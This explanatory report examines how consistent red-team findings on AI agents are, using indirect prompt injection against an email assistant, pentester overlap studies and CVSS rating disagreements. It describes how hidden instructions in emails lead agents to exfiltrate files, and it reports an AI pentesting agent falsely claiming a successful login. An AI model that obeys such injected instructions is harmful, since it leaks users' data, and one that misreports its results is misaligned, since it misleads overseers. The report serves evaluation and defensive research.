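# How reliable red-teaming results are for AI agents

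## What a red-team result on an AI agent consists of

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. The term came to AI from cybersecurity. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a red team as a group of people who imitate a potential adversary to show an organisation what a successful attack would do and which defences work. The term is used more loosely in AI. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) reviewed industry cases and the research literature and found the term's precise meaning still unsettled.

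An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as email, a browser or a command line, that takes actions over several steps. A company may use a red team's report on an agent to decide whether to release it, engineers may use it to decide what to fix first, and a customer may use it to choose between two products. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) notes that regulators have also begun to rely on safety evaluations of this kind. So it matters whether a second team testing the same agent would write the same report.

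Much of the testing concerns indirect prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, divert it from its user's task. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 account of tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attributes the problem to the model receiving the developer's trusted instructions and a stranger's text as one input, with no clear line between them.

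### From a hidden instruction to a line in a report

Suppose an employee asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. One message, from a stranger, contains hidden instructions to forward a private file to an outside address, and the assistant forwards the file.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains how Microsoft's red team breaks a successful attack into parts, using an email-summarising assistant as an example. The team records the system under test, the actor the testers imitate, the techniques and exact steps, the weakness that let the attack through, and the impact. These parts and the evidence make up a finding, which is one reported weakness.

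A red team first chooses a scenario, which consists of a task for the agent, a place the attacker controls and a harmful action to trigger. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment that many later studies use, combines users' tasks with attackers' tasks to make 629 such pairs. Another team might pick a different file, employee request or hiding place for the attack, and the hiding place alone can change the result a great deal. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with the same malicious text, placed either in the data that a tool returned or in the tool's written description. The move reversed which model was more vulnerable in 35 of the 78 pairs of models. It raised the attack success rate against Gemini-3-Flash from 8.8% to 74.6% and lowered it against GPT-4.1 from 54.9% to 6.8%. Two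 competent teams could therefore, without either making a mistake, give a buyer opposite advice about which model makes the safer email assistant.

The attacks are another part of a red-team result. CAISI's staff tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, with the strongest attack already in AgentDojo, and 11% of attempts succeeded. They then worked with red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for the same model. When they tried these on tasks they had held back, 81% of attempts succeeded.

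A red-team result depends on the attackers' persistence as well as their skill. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 participants attacked a simulated email assistant very like the one in the example. Teams that eventually got past a text-classifying filter made an average of 89 submissions before their first success. For a filter built on a language model, the average was 506. In both cases, the spread between teams was larger than the average. A team limited to 50 emails could truthfully have reported that it found nothing. This is why a red team needs a threat model, which states what the attackers want, what they know, what they control and what resources they have.

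The assistant may also respond differently to the same email sent twice. CAISI made 25 attempts at each of five malicious tasks. A single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on average (the one-shot rate), but at least one of the 25 succeeded in 80% of cases (an any-of-K rate, with K = 25). If the assistant ignores the forwarding email once, that is therefore only weak evidence that it would ignore it again.

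After each attempt, a judge decides whether it succeeded. The judge can be a person, a fixed rule or another language model. Debenedetti and colleagues use rules that inspect what changed in the simulated mailbox or bank account, because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack a model acting as judge. Even with rules, somebody has to decide what counts as success, and the same submissions can produce very different success rates depending on that choice. In the first phase of the email contest, an attack had to get past the defences and make the assistant send a particular text to a particular address. Out of about 371,000 submissions, 7,200 got past the defences and triggered the sending tool, 6,100 of those had the right address, and 3,000 had the right text as well. A judge who accepts any undetected sending would report 1.9%, and one who requires the right address and text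 would report 0.8%. The defences flagged another 34,000 submissions that also triggered the tool, so a judge who ignored the defences would report about 11%.

Someone then rates how serious the weakness is, separately from whether the attack worked. In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed a flaw in its 365 Copilot assistant that let an outsider extract company data through an email. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10, or "critical", under CVSS, a standard scoring method for software flaws. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711*, a vulnerability tracker page, lists the US National Vulnerability Database's score of 7.5, or "high", for the same flaw. The change log in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Command Injection Vulnerability* (2025) records both raters' answers to the eight scoring questions. They gave the same answer to six, including that the loss of confidentiality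 was high, but disagreed on whether the damage reached beyond the flawed component and whether the attacker could alter data as well as read it.

Last, the team chooses how to summarize its results. CAISI's 57% is an average over tasks that range from sending a harmless email to downloading and running a malicious program, and the rates for the separate tasks differed widely. Abdelnabi and colleagues distrusted the raw share of successful submissions because it depends on where contestants spend their effort. They preferred the share of teams that eventually broke a given set-up. Fewer than 1% of all first-phase submissions succeeded, yet 60% of the teams that tried the data-theft level against GPT-4o-mini protected by a text classifier eventually succeeded.

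### Five sources of variation

If two reports on the email assistant disagree, the cause could be a difference in the team, the attempt, the judge, the severity rater, or the agent's version or set-up. To find out which, testers have to repeat the work, varying one of these while keeping the others fixed.

| Source of variation | A repeat that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Team | A second team starts afresh on the same assistant, with the same time and rules, and chooses its own scenarios and emails |
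| Attempt | The same team sends the identical email again to a freshly reset assistant |
| Judge | Two judges separately decide which of the same recorded runs count as leaks |
| Severity rater | Two raters score the same written finding |
| Version or set-up | The same emails go to the assistant after a model update, or with different tools, permissions or memory |

Few published comparisons are this clean. Between the two phases of the email contest, the organisers updated the filters, rewrote prompts and added a blocklist all at once, and Abdelnabi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much each change contributed to the lower success rate. Kaur points out more generally that any observed harm rate depends jointly on the model, the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling, so a change in any of the last four shifts the rate even when the model stays the same.

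### Why an agent is harder to test twice than ordinary software

A penetration test is a time-limited, authorised attack on ordinary software or a network, and it produces a list of vulnerabilities. Testers may disagree about what to look for, but once one of them has found a flaw, others can normally reproduce it by following the same steps. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe traditional vulnerabilities as "usually reproducible, explainable, and straightforward to assess in terms of severity", though the two Copilot scores suggest that severity is harder to assess than this, at least where AI is involved. They note that when a prompt has produced a harmful response from a language model once, it is still unclear how likely it is to do so again.

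This makes repairs hard to check. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes tests that pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the system, so developers cannot tell whether a failure comes from a real defect, random sampling or the environment. If the forwarding email works on one attempt in five, an engineer who patches the assistant and resends the email once has a four-in-five chance of seeing no leak even if the patch does nothing.

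Setting the model's "temperature" to zero, which turns off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words, does not eliminate this variation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs of coding agents, ten for each of 500 tasks in every configuration. The score for a full pass through the tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between passes, and temperature zero did not reliably shrink the spread. Small differences in how the hardware does arithmetic and groups requests can still change a word. Runs often diverge within the first few percent of the text. Each action and its result feed into the next step, so a small early difference can grow into a different plan.

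In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured which parts of an agent's behaviour repeat. Six models each did 19 office-type tasks ten times, with simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. On a scale where 1 means identical, the order of tool calls scored 0.87 and the arguments (the details the agent fills in, such as a date or a search term) scored 0.69. The differences in arguments did little harm in ordinary tasks. They probably matter more in an attack on the email assistant, where the arguments are the recipient's address and the file, and a strict judge counts a leak only if both are right.

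The target also varies, because a red team tests both the model and the software around it, which passes the model messages and carries out its tool calls. In the runs that Bjarnason and colleagues collected, the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the coding tasks with one such program and 34.9% with another. In the email contest, GPT-4o-mini was hardest to hijack when it had only two emails to read. An assistant without permission to email outside addresses cannot leak a file that way, whatever it reads. An assistant that keeps notes between sessions may start the second attempt in a different state from the first, unless the testers reset it.

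### A list of findings and a rate

Red teams report their results as a list of findings for engineers to work through, or as an attack success rate, the share of attempts (or sometimes of attack goals) that succeed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from the older lists towards success rates, as companies and researchers use the rates to claim that one system is safer than another or that a fix has worked.

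When a red-team result is a list of weaknesses, its reliability is how much it overlaps with another team's list. If one team reports eight weaknesses in the email assistant and another reports ten, and four are the same, the teams have found fourteen different weaknesses, and 29% of them are on both lists. The overlap depends on what counts as the same weakness. Hidden text in an email and hidden text in a calendar invitation, for example, might be one weakness or two.

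A rate is reliable if separate measurements of it differ by no more than chance would produce. Two teams can both measure 20% with entirely different emails. They can also find the same weakness but measure rates of 5% and 60%, because one team spent a week refining the wording.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public competition in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against each model, but the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models. A list recording only whether attackers can hijack a model would therefore be the same for all 13 and would omit this difference.

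The products also differ in how much evidence a blank result provides. One reproduced leak is strong evidence that the assistant can leak, even if it rarely does. An empty list is weak evidence when the failure is rare. Kaur calculates that 520 clean trials shift the odds between a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and one of 1 in 2,000 by a factor of only 0.77, where 1 would mean no evidence. When failures are common, a clean result can be more informative than a failure. For distinguishing a rate of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 200, 520 clean trials are stronger evidence than a single failure among them would be.

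### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely the results would agree if the same team or another team repeated the test. Validity is how well the test measures what its users say it measures. Chouldechova and colleagues link reliability to sampling variation, which scatters results, and validity to bias, which shifts them all in the same direction.

A test of the email assistant can be reliable without being valid. Two teams that run the same published attacks many times and apply the same rule would probably get similar results, close to CAISI's 11%. If they report this as the risk from a determined attacker, both are wrong by a wide margin, since attackers who tailored their work to the model reached 81%. A low rate can also occur because the model is unable to do the task. In the email contest, almost no attack worked on the small model Phi-3 when it had to read several emails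 wrapped in a protective format. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that the model could not cope with the formatting. If so, repeated tests would keep producing low rates without showing that the model can resist attacks.

Judges can also agree perfectly and still measure the wrong thing if the input they are judging is distorted, as Caban (2026) points out in *Measurement Without Validity*. Of the 55 papers on evaluating agents that Caban surveyed, 26 gave no figure for agreement between raters that corrected for chance. Checks of whether one judge would decide the same way twice are rarer still. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count that found such checks reported in 56 of more than 80,000 papers in an archive of language-processing research.

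The opposite case is a sound test that is too small. Suppose a skilled team writes fresh emails for the exact assistant the company will deploy, and a careful judge checks whether the file really left. If the true one-shot rate is 20% and each team makes ten independent attempts, about one team in nine would see no leaks, and about one in eight would see four or more and report a rate of 40% or higher. The method is unbiased, since the average over many teams would be close to 20%, but a company that commissions one test gets only one team's result. Some measurement specialists would not call such a test valid, because they treat reliability as a precondition for validity. Lists of weaknesses can be unreliable in the same way. Two expert teams may each report five real and serious weaknesses in the assistant and have none in common.

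## What different penetration testers find on the same system

Ten security professionals tested the same university network, and more than half of the valid findings were each reported by only one of them. For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid each tester $2,000 to attack the computer science networks of a large research university. The target had about 8,000 hosts (computers and other connected devices), some open to the internet and others reachable only through the university's private connection. Each tester received the same written instructions, a student-level account and an identical virtual machine with standard hacking tools. The researchers asked for at least ten hours of work and told the testers to aim for the best value to a client, prioritizing severe vulnerabilities.

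The testers were well qualified. All ten held professional certificates, seven had already discovered flaws in published software, and one ran a penetration-testing firm.

The testers submitted 71 findings, and Lin and colleagues accepted 69 as valid. Testers often reported the same vulnerability, so the valid findings covered 49 distinct ones. Each tester had between 3 and 13 valid findings. The average was 6.9, so a typical tester reported about one in seven of the 49 vulnerabilities.

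Two vulnerabilities account for much of the repetition. Eight testers found that they could take control of a Windows machine remotely without logging in, and six found a server-management console that still accepted its factory password. That leaves 55 reports for the other 47 vulnerabilities, so at most eight of those had more than one finder, and at least 39 of the 49 were found by only one tester each.

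Two of the ten testers, chosen at random, would together have found 12 to 13 distinct vulnerabilities on average, with only about one found by both, an overlap of about 9%. Five testers would have found about 28 of the 49. The tenth would still have added about four that the other nine had missed, so an eleventh would probably have found more. Statisticians can use such overlaps to estimate how many vulnerabilities remain undiscovered.

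The testers also differed on some of the dangerous vulnerabilities. Every tester found at least one critical vulnerability, and the two that most testers found were both critical, but those two were easy to detect. On a ten-point scale of detection difficulty, Lin and colleagues gave the Windows machine a 1 and the management console a 3. Only one tester reported a critical flaw in a web application that exposed users' login details. If the university had hired only the other nine, every report would have included a critical finding, but none would have mentioned this flaw.

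The figure of 49 also depends on how finely one counts. One tester listed outdated versions of the same management console as three findings, while another combined several weaknesses in the encryption of remote logins into one.

### Why the ten lists differed

The study cannot separate the effect of the testers' skill from the effects of the time they worked, the targets they chose and luck. Lin and colleagues say their sample was too small for adequately powered statistical tests, and nobody tested the network twice.

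Skill presumably matters, but the testers' credentials were a poor guide to their results here. The owner of the penetration-testing firm had five valid findings, below the average. Lin and colleagues thought the strongest testers combined automated scans with careful manual analysis, while weaker ones trusted their tools too much and missed opportunities. This is a reasonable hypothesis but not much more, because they based it on watching ten people whose results they already knew.

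It is hard to judge whether spending more time helped testers succeed, because the study measured time crudely. Lin and colleagues counted a tester as active if they had typed something within a three-minute window, and found no correlation between active time and success. But some testers started long scans and came back later for the results, so their tools were working while they were not typing. The top scorer had also done a good deal of reconnaissance before receiving the virtual machine, and so could get more done in ten hours than the others.

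With ten hours for 8,000 hosts, or four and a half seconds per host, the testers had to choose what to investigate. One of the strongest testers noticed a directory server in an early scan, logged it as "less interesting but still worth investigating later", and never went back. Other testers investigated it and reported a vulnerability. The first tester could have found it too by choosing differently, so the difference seems to reflect that choice rather than skill.

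A smaller target removes much of this choice, but people still disagree. When 30 hired developers reviewed the code of one small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, none found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. A long list of findings can therefore reflect a readiness to report as well as skill at finding vulnerabilities.

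A live network can also change between tests. The university's IT staff worked with the researchers to assess and patch what the testers reported, so if a patch went in between two tests, the later tester faced a slightly different system. Lin and colleagues propose building copies of such networks that researchers can rerun, which would solve this problem. A human tester would still remember the first attempt, though, and so could not repeat the test from scratch.

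Even the ranking of the testers depends on how Lin and colleagues chose to score vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability earned points for severity (8 for critical, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for informational) plus points for difficulty. If the tester exploited the vulnerability, the difficulty points were its detection grade plus its exploitation grade. If the tester only verified that it existed, they were the detection grade minus a fifth of the exploitation grade. A vulnerability with a detection grade of 2 and an exploitation grade of 5 was therefore worth 7 difficulty points to a tester who exploited it and 1 to a tester who only verified it.

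Two testers each had 13 valid findings, but one came first with 111.4 points and the other came fourth with 85.8, behind an AI tester and another person. On severity points alone, they would have swapped places. Lin and colleagues wanted the scoring to reward technical sophistication, and they acknowledge that this departs from normal practice, in which testers go for whatever is easiest to exploit. A client who mainly wants a long list of serious problems to fix might prefer the tester who came fourth.

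### AI testers on the same network

Lin and colleagues also had AI agents test the network, using the same kind of virtual machine. They built one agent, ARTEMIS, for the study. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns tasks to sub-agents, and a separate module tries to reproduce each vulnerability before reporting it. The other agents were existing programs, some made for coding and some for security work.

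| Software | Model | Findings submitted | Valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | Five supervising models, with Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |
| MAPTA | GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Incalmo | GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | none |

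GPT-5 produced between zero and six valid findings, depending on the software that ran it. It refused the task in MAPTA, and Incalmo got stuck in the early stages. Claude Sonnet 4 refused the task in Claude Code but carried it out in CyAgent and ARTEMIS. Run times also varied widely. Codex ended its own run in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while the ARTEMIS runs lasted 16 hours, of which Lin and colleagues counted the first ten.

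The two versions of ARTEMIS submitted 11 findings each, of which six were valid for one version and nine for the other. Judging by their titles, the two sets of valid findings share at most one or two weaknesses. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap in scores to the strength of the models. That may be right, but each version ran only once, and a second run of the same version might have differed just as much. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran Claude Mythos Preview ten times against a simulated company network, the model completed the whole 32-step attack in three runs, so any single run could have given the wrong idea of what the model can do.

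ARTEMIS also made more false reports than the human testers. Of its 22 submissions over the two runs, six were wrong and one was a duplicate. The ten professionals had one invalid finding and one duplicate among 71. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password because the server returned a success code. The server had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at a screen would have noticed at once. The module meant to reproduce each vulnerability did not prevent such mistakes. An owner who counts raw submissions would therefore overrate an AI tester compared with a human one.

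People and agents missed different things, partly because of their tools. ARTEMIS had trouble with graphical interfaces and overlooked the Windows machine that eight people had found. It reported minor misconfigurations in the remote-control software and moved on. But both versions of ARTEMIS found the factory-password problem on an older management console, which no human tester reported. Modern browsers refused to open the console's web page, and the people gave up, while ARTEMIS worked from the command line and didn't need a browser. Ten human reports that omitted this console would have been poor evidence that it was safe, since the testers all faced the same obstacle.

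Lin and colleagues then checked whether ARTEMIS could find four vulnerabilities that people had found and it had missed. They gave the GPT-5 version hints at five levels of detail, from a full description down to the name of the host, with up to two hours for each. It found all four at least once. It needed the most detailed hint to find the flaw that exposed login details. It found another flaw with the fullest hint and with a vague one, but ran out of time with the hint in between. Some of this is probably luck, because the agent had only one try at each level. Still, it seems that ARTEMIS often had the technical ability but failed to notice where to use it. Similarly, many developers who miss a well-known type of flaw find it once someone warns them that it is there.

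AI attackers have improved a great deal since that study. The network in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) had been through a security design review and had no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, still beat it in all 12 runs. The network's owner can't tell from those successes alone whether the runs used the same weaknesses, and a more capable tester does not necessarily produce a more complete list.

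More recent work suggests that AI testers still differ in what they find. PentesterLab (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had 45 agents look for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents coordinated through a shared forum and could specialise, share tools and follow promising leads. They found many vulnerabilities that independently assigned agents missed, but the two groups' findings overlapped surprisingly little, so neither approach could replace the other.

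The distinction between human and AI testers has also become less clear. The security company Trend Micro reports that every team at the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 used language models in some part of its work and saw high rates of false positives while searching. If Lin and colleagues recruited ten professionals today, many would presumably use an AI assistant. Their lists might then overlap more, but testers who relied on the same model might also miss the same things.

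Repeat runs are affordable with AI testers. A 16-hour run of ARTEMIS with GPT-5 cost $291, so six runs would have cost less than one professional's fee. A researcher can also start each run with no memory of the last, and so measure how much the list of findings depends on luck.

### Four methods on one medical records system

Testers who use different methods can disagree more than the ten professionals did. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) compared four techniques on OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system with almost four million lines of code. In scripted testing, people wrote 131 test cases, mostly from a published security checklist, and carried them out by hand. In exploratory testing, 62 students on a graduate security course each spent three hours looking for any vulnerabilities they could find. Two automated tools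 attacked the running program, and two others scanned its source code for suspicious patterns.

| Technique | Vulnerabilities | More severe ones | Found by no other technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-code scanning | 823 | 142 | 822 |
| Exploratory testing | 185 | 165 | 157 |
| Scripted testing | 37 | 32 | 11 |
| Automated attacks | 23 | 17 | 13 |

Together the four techniques found 1,033 distinct vulnerabilities. Only 30 were found by more than one technique, and just one was found by all four. The source-code scanners found most of them, but the overlap is also low without the scanners. The other three techniques found 211 vulnerabilities, and 14% of those were found by at least two.

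Tools of the same type found almost entirely different vulnerabilities. The two source-code scanners had ten vulnerabilities in common out of 823. One scanner found all 58 of the pair's injection flaws, which let an attacker slip commands or code into a program through its input, and the other found none. Luck is unlikely to explain that gap, because the scanners apply different rules and running either one again would not have closed it.

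The counts don't rank the techniques fairly because the effort behind them differed so much. The students spent a combined 186 hours on exploratory testing. One of the automated attack tools kept running out of memory, so Elder and colleagues based the inputs for both tools on only six of the scripted test cases. The study covers a single system, and most of its exploratory testers had little security experience before the course. Its evidence on overlap is more useful than its evidence on which technique is best, though the overlap could also change if every technique had the same time and equipment.

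The students, working in 13 separate teams, wrote more than 390 scripted test cases. Many were duplicates because the teams generally chose the easier security concepts. Elder and colleagues kept 86 after removing the duplicates and the poor-quality cases. The ten professionals on the university network had also agreed mainly on things that were easy to detect. Agreement between two teams may therefore mean only that both have covered the obvious problems.

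To compare results, Elder and colleagues counted two problems as separate vulnerabilities if developers could fix them independently. When they were unsure, they kept the problems separate. Under this rule, the source-code scanners' 948 correct alerts amounted to 823 vulnerabilities, but the automated attack tools' 787 correct alerts amounted to only 23, because many different inputs triggered the same flaw.

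This may explain a large discrepancy with earlier research. Elder and colleagues followed up two studies from 2011 and 2013 by Austin and colleagues, which used the same techniques on smaller medical records systems. Austin and colleagues reported 710 vulnerabilities from automated attacks on one of those systems. Elder and colleagues suspect that this was a count of alerts, but cannot confirm it because the earlier studies do not give their counting rules.

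Austin and colleagues also show that finding no vulnerabilities can be weak evidence that a system is secure. On one of their systems, a tester working alone did 15 hours of exploratory testing and found nothing, while an automated tool attacking the same system produced 22 correct alerts. On another, a team of six found eight vulnerabilities in a combined 30 hours of exploratory testing.

### What carries over to AI agents

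A red team that tests an agent also has to choose where to hide its attacks and which harmful actions to try to trigger. Two teams with a week each will probably start in different places, and there is little reason to expect their findings to overlap more than the professionals' did, except for the easiest attacks. A team that can read the assistant's source code may also find different weaknesses from a team that can only send it emails.

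The main difference between testing an agent and testing a network is that an agent can respond differently to the same attack, so a tester can try the right attack and still miss a weakness. On the university network, testers who missed the factory password had usually not looked at that console or had given up on it.

Suppose two equally skilled testers each send the same malicious email five times to an assistant that obeys it, and leaks data, one time in five. Each tester has a 67% chance of seeing at least one leak. There is a 44% chance that only one of them sees a leak, in which case their reports would disagree even though they ran the same test. There is also an 11% chance that neither sees one, in which case their reports would agree but both miss the weakness. It is therefore hard to compare two red teams' lists of weaknesses unless the teams also record which attacks failed and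 how often they tried each one.

Counting findings is also harder for AI agents, because an attacker can word an email in endless ways, while a network has a limited number of hosts that can be listed. Two red teams might each produce 50 emails that make the assistant forward a private file, with no two emails alike. Their overlap would be zero if one counts emails and complete if one counts the underlying weakness.

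The rule that Elder and colleagues used helps only partly, because the number of vulnerabilities depends on how the company fixes the problem. If the company stops the assistant from sending anything to outside addresses, all 100 emails fail at once and count as one vulnerability. If it retrains the model to ignore hidden instructions, some wordings may stop working while others still succeed, and the same 100 emails would then count as several. Unless two red teams agree on how to count before they start, the overlap between their lists will mean very little.

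It is easier to compare testers on an agent than on a live network, because a company can give ten testers identical copies of its assistant and reset each copy after every attempt. It can then rerun one tester's successful attacks many times, alongside the others' failed ones. If a second tester's failed attack email works one time in five when rerun, that tester had the right idea and was unlucky. If the second tester never tried anything similar, their results differ because they tried different kinds of attack.

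## How consistently people rate the severity of the same flaw

Two testers who find the same flaw may still disagree about how serious it is. Companies usually fix the most severe flaws first, so the rating can determine whether engineers repair an email assistant that leaks data this week or next quarter. Most of the evidence on such disagreements concerns ordinary software and CVSS, a severity scoring system maintained by FIRST, an international association of security response teams. Most of the studies below used CVSS version 3, which came before the newer version 4.0.

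### How CVSS turns answers into a score

A rater answers eight questions about a flaw. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) lists the number attached to each answer.

| Question | Answers and their values |
|---|---|
| Attack vector: from where can the attacker reach the flaw? | Any network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical contact 0.2 |
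| Attack complexity: does the attack need special preparation or knowledge? | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required: what access must the attacker already have? | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 (0.68 and 0.5 for low and high if scope changes) |
| User interaction: must someone other than the attacker take part? | No 0.85, yes 0.62 |
| Scope: does the harm spread beyond what the flawed component controls? | Unchanged or changed (this selects the formula) |
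| Loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability (three questions) | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the official formula. Exploitability, or how easy the attack is, equals 8.22 times the product of the first four values. To calculate L, which is used to find the impact, the rater subtracts each of the three losses from 1, multiplies the results together and subtracts the product from 1. Impact is 6.42 × L when scope is unchanged and 7.52 × (L − 0.029) − 3.25 × (L − 0.02)¹⁵ when it changes. The score is the sum of exploitability and impact, multiplied by 1.08 if scope changes, then capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. A flaw with no impact scores 0. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are "medium", 7.0 to 8.9 "high", and 9.0 or above "critical".

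The maintainers of CVSS sorted a set of real vulnerabilities by severity and hired mathematicians to fit a formula to their judgments. The result looks arbitrary, and FIRST's specification doesn't explain the fifteenth power. Mell and colleagues later asked 12 of the maintainers to compare 66 common combinations of answers. On average, the official scores were 0.13 points away from the nearest set of scores that fully matched the experts' combined opinion, and the largest gap was 0.40. This is good evidence that the formula reflects its maintainers' judgments, but it doesn't show that those judgments about harm are right. The same answers always produce the same score, so two raters' scores can differ only if they answer a question differently.

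### One malicious email, four scores

Suppose the email assistant from the earlier example reads a stranger's message and forwards a private file. The attacker works over the internet, can send the email at any time and needs no account. The only harm is a high loss of confidentiality. Raters who agree on all of this must still settle two questions.

Raters must decide whether the attack needs a user's help. The employee has to ask for a summary before the assistant reads the email, which could count as user action. But the attacker doesn't have to trick the employee into doing anything unusual, and if the assistant sorted incoming mail automatically, the attack wouldn't need anyone's help.

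Raters must also decide whether the harm spread beyond the flawed component. If that component is the assistant alone, the harm reached another system, because the file was in the company's document store. But a rater who treats the assistant and everything it can open as one product would conclude that the harm didn't spread.

| | Harm does not count as spreading | Harm counts as spreading |
|---|---|---|
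| Reading the email counts as user action | 6.5 (medium) | 7.4 (high) |
| Reading the email does not count as user action | 7.5 (high) | 8.6 (high) |

Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.835 if the attack needs user action and 3.887 if it doesn't. Impact is 3.595 if the harm stays within the component and 3.993 if it spreads. The lowest score is 2.835 + 3.595 = 6.43, which rounds up to 6.5. The highest is 1.08 × (3.887 + 3.993) = 8.51, which rounds up to 8.6.

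The two published scores for the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw fit this pattern. The US National Vulnerability Database gives it 7.5, the score when the attack needs no user action and the harm doesn't spread. Counting the harm as spreading raises the score to 8.6. Adding a low loss of integrity, because the attacker could alter some data, raises it to 9.3, the other rater's score.

### What 196 CVSS users answered

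Professional raters disagree about how severe the same flaw is. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 196 people who assessed vulnerabilities with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and had used it for an average of 6.5 years. Each participant rated four of eight written descriptions of flaws, so nearly 100 people rated each flaw.

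The flaw most like the malicious email was stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code on a web page and the code runs whenever someone visits. In the survey, 58% answered that this needed user action and 42% that it didn't. FIRST's official examples count visiting the page as user action. By the same reasoning, asking an assistant for a summary would probably count too, yet both raters of the Copilot flaw answered that no user action was needed. Participants agreed more often about a related flaw in which the victim has to click on a malicious link, with 76% answering that user action was necessary.

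The answers on scope were close to random. For each of the five flaws that Wunder and colleagues examined on this question, about 60% of participants answered that scope was unchanged and 40% that it changed. Two raters picked at random would therefore disagree about 48% of the time, compared with 50% if they had tossed coins. The split was the same whichever answer was correct under the official guidance, which suggests that the answers had little to do with the flaw.

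Participants also disagreed about the attack vector. About 60% classed a flaw triggered by opening a malicious PDF as local, because the fault is in software on the victim's computer. The other 40% classed it as a network attack, because the file usually arrives over the internet.

If raters split in these proportions on the email assistant's leak (58 to 42 on user action and 60 to 40 on scope), and the two answers are independent, only 27% of pairs of raters would give it the same score. In 45% of pairs, one rater would call the leak medium and the other high.

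These figures may overstate the usual disagreement, because Wunder and colleagues chose questions that experts had described as contentious. An earlier survey by Holm and Afridi, which their paper cites, used mostly randomly selected vulnerabilities and an older version of CVSS, and 38% of its ratings still fell in a different severity band from the US database's.

However, Wunder and colleagues did not analyse the questions whose answers depend most on context, such as how much confidential data an attacker could reach. Participants left 67 comments saying they lacked the context to rate the three kinds of loss, compared with nine for scope and three for user action. Context probably matters even more for AI agents, because the loss depends on which files and accounts the agent can open. If some raters rated the leak of one private file as only a low loss of confidentiality, the lowest score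 for the malicious email would fall from 6.5 to 4.3.

### The same raters nine months later

Wunder and colleagues invited participants back after nine months, and 59 took part. Each rated two flaws they had rated before, mixed with two new ones, and 68% placed at least one of the repeated flaws in a different severity band than they had the first time.

The 59 people made 118 repeat ratings, and 51 of these moved to another severity band, so the share of ratings that changed was 43%, not 68%. The rate ranged from about a third to just over half, depending on the flaw. Of the ratings that moved, 27 went up and 24 went down, so the participants had not generally become stricter or more lenient. They seem to have been unsure and to have decided differently the second time.

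The researchers had again picked difficult cases. People had rated two of the four flaws inconsistently in the first survey. The other two were weaknesses that make an attack easier but do no damage themselves, such as a web server that reveals its version number. A flaw that does no damage should score 0 under the CVSS rules, but fewer than 10% of participants in the main survey gave either weakness a 0. Some worked backwards from the score they wanted. One chose "physical" as the attack vector to force a low score, and another thought that 0 would misrepresent the severity. Red teams will face similar cases when an agent reveals its hidden instructions but nothing else.

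### Why raters disagree

More experienced raters were no better at giving the answers that the official guidance supports. Training courses and self-rated knowledge of the official documents made no clear difference either. Raters did better if they consulted the documents while scoring or correctly answered seven factual questions about them. All the personal factors together explained only about 12% of the variation in accuracy.

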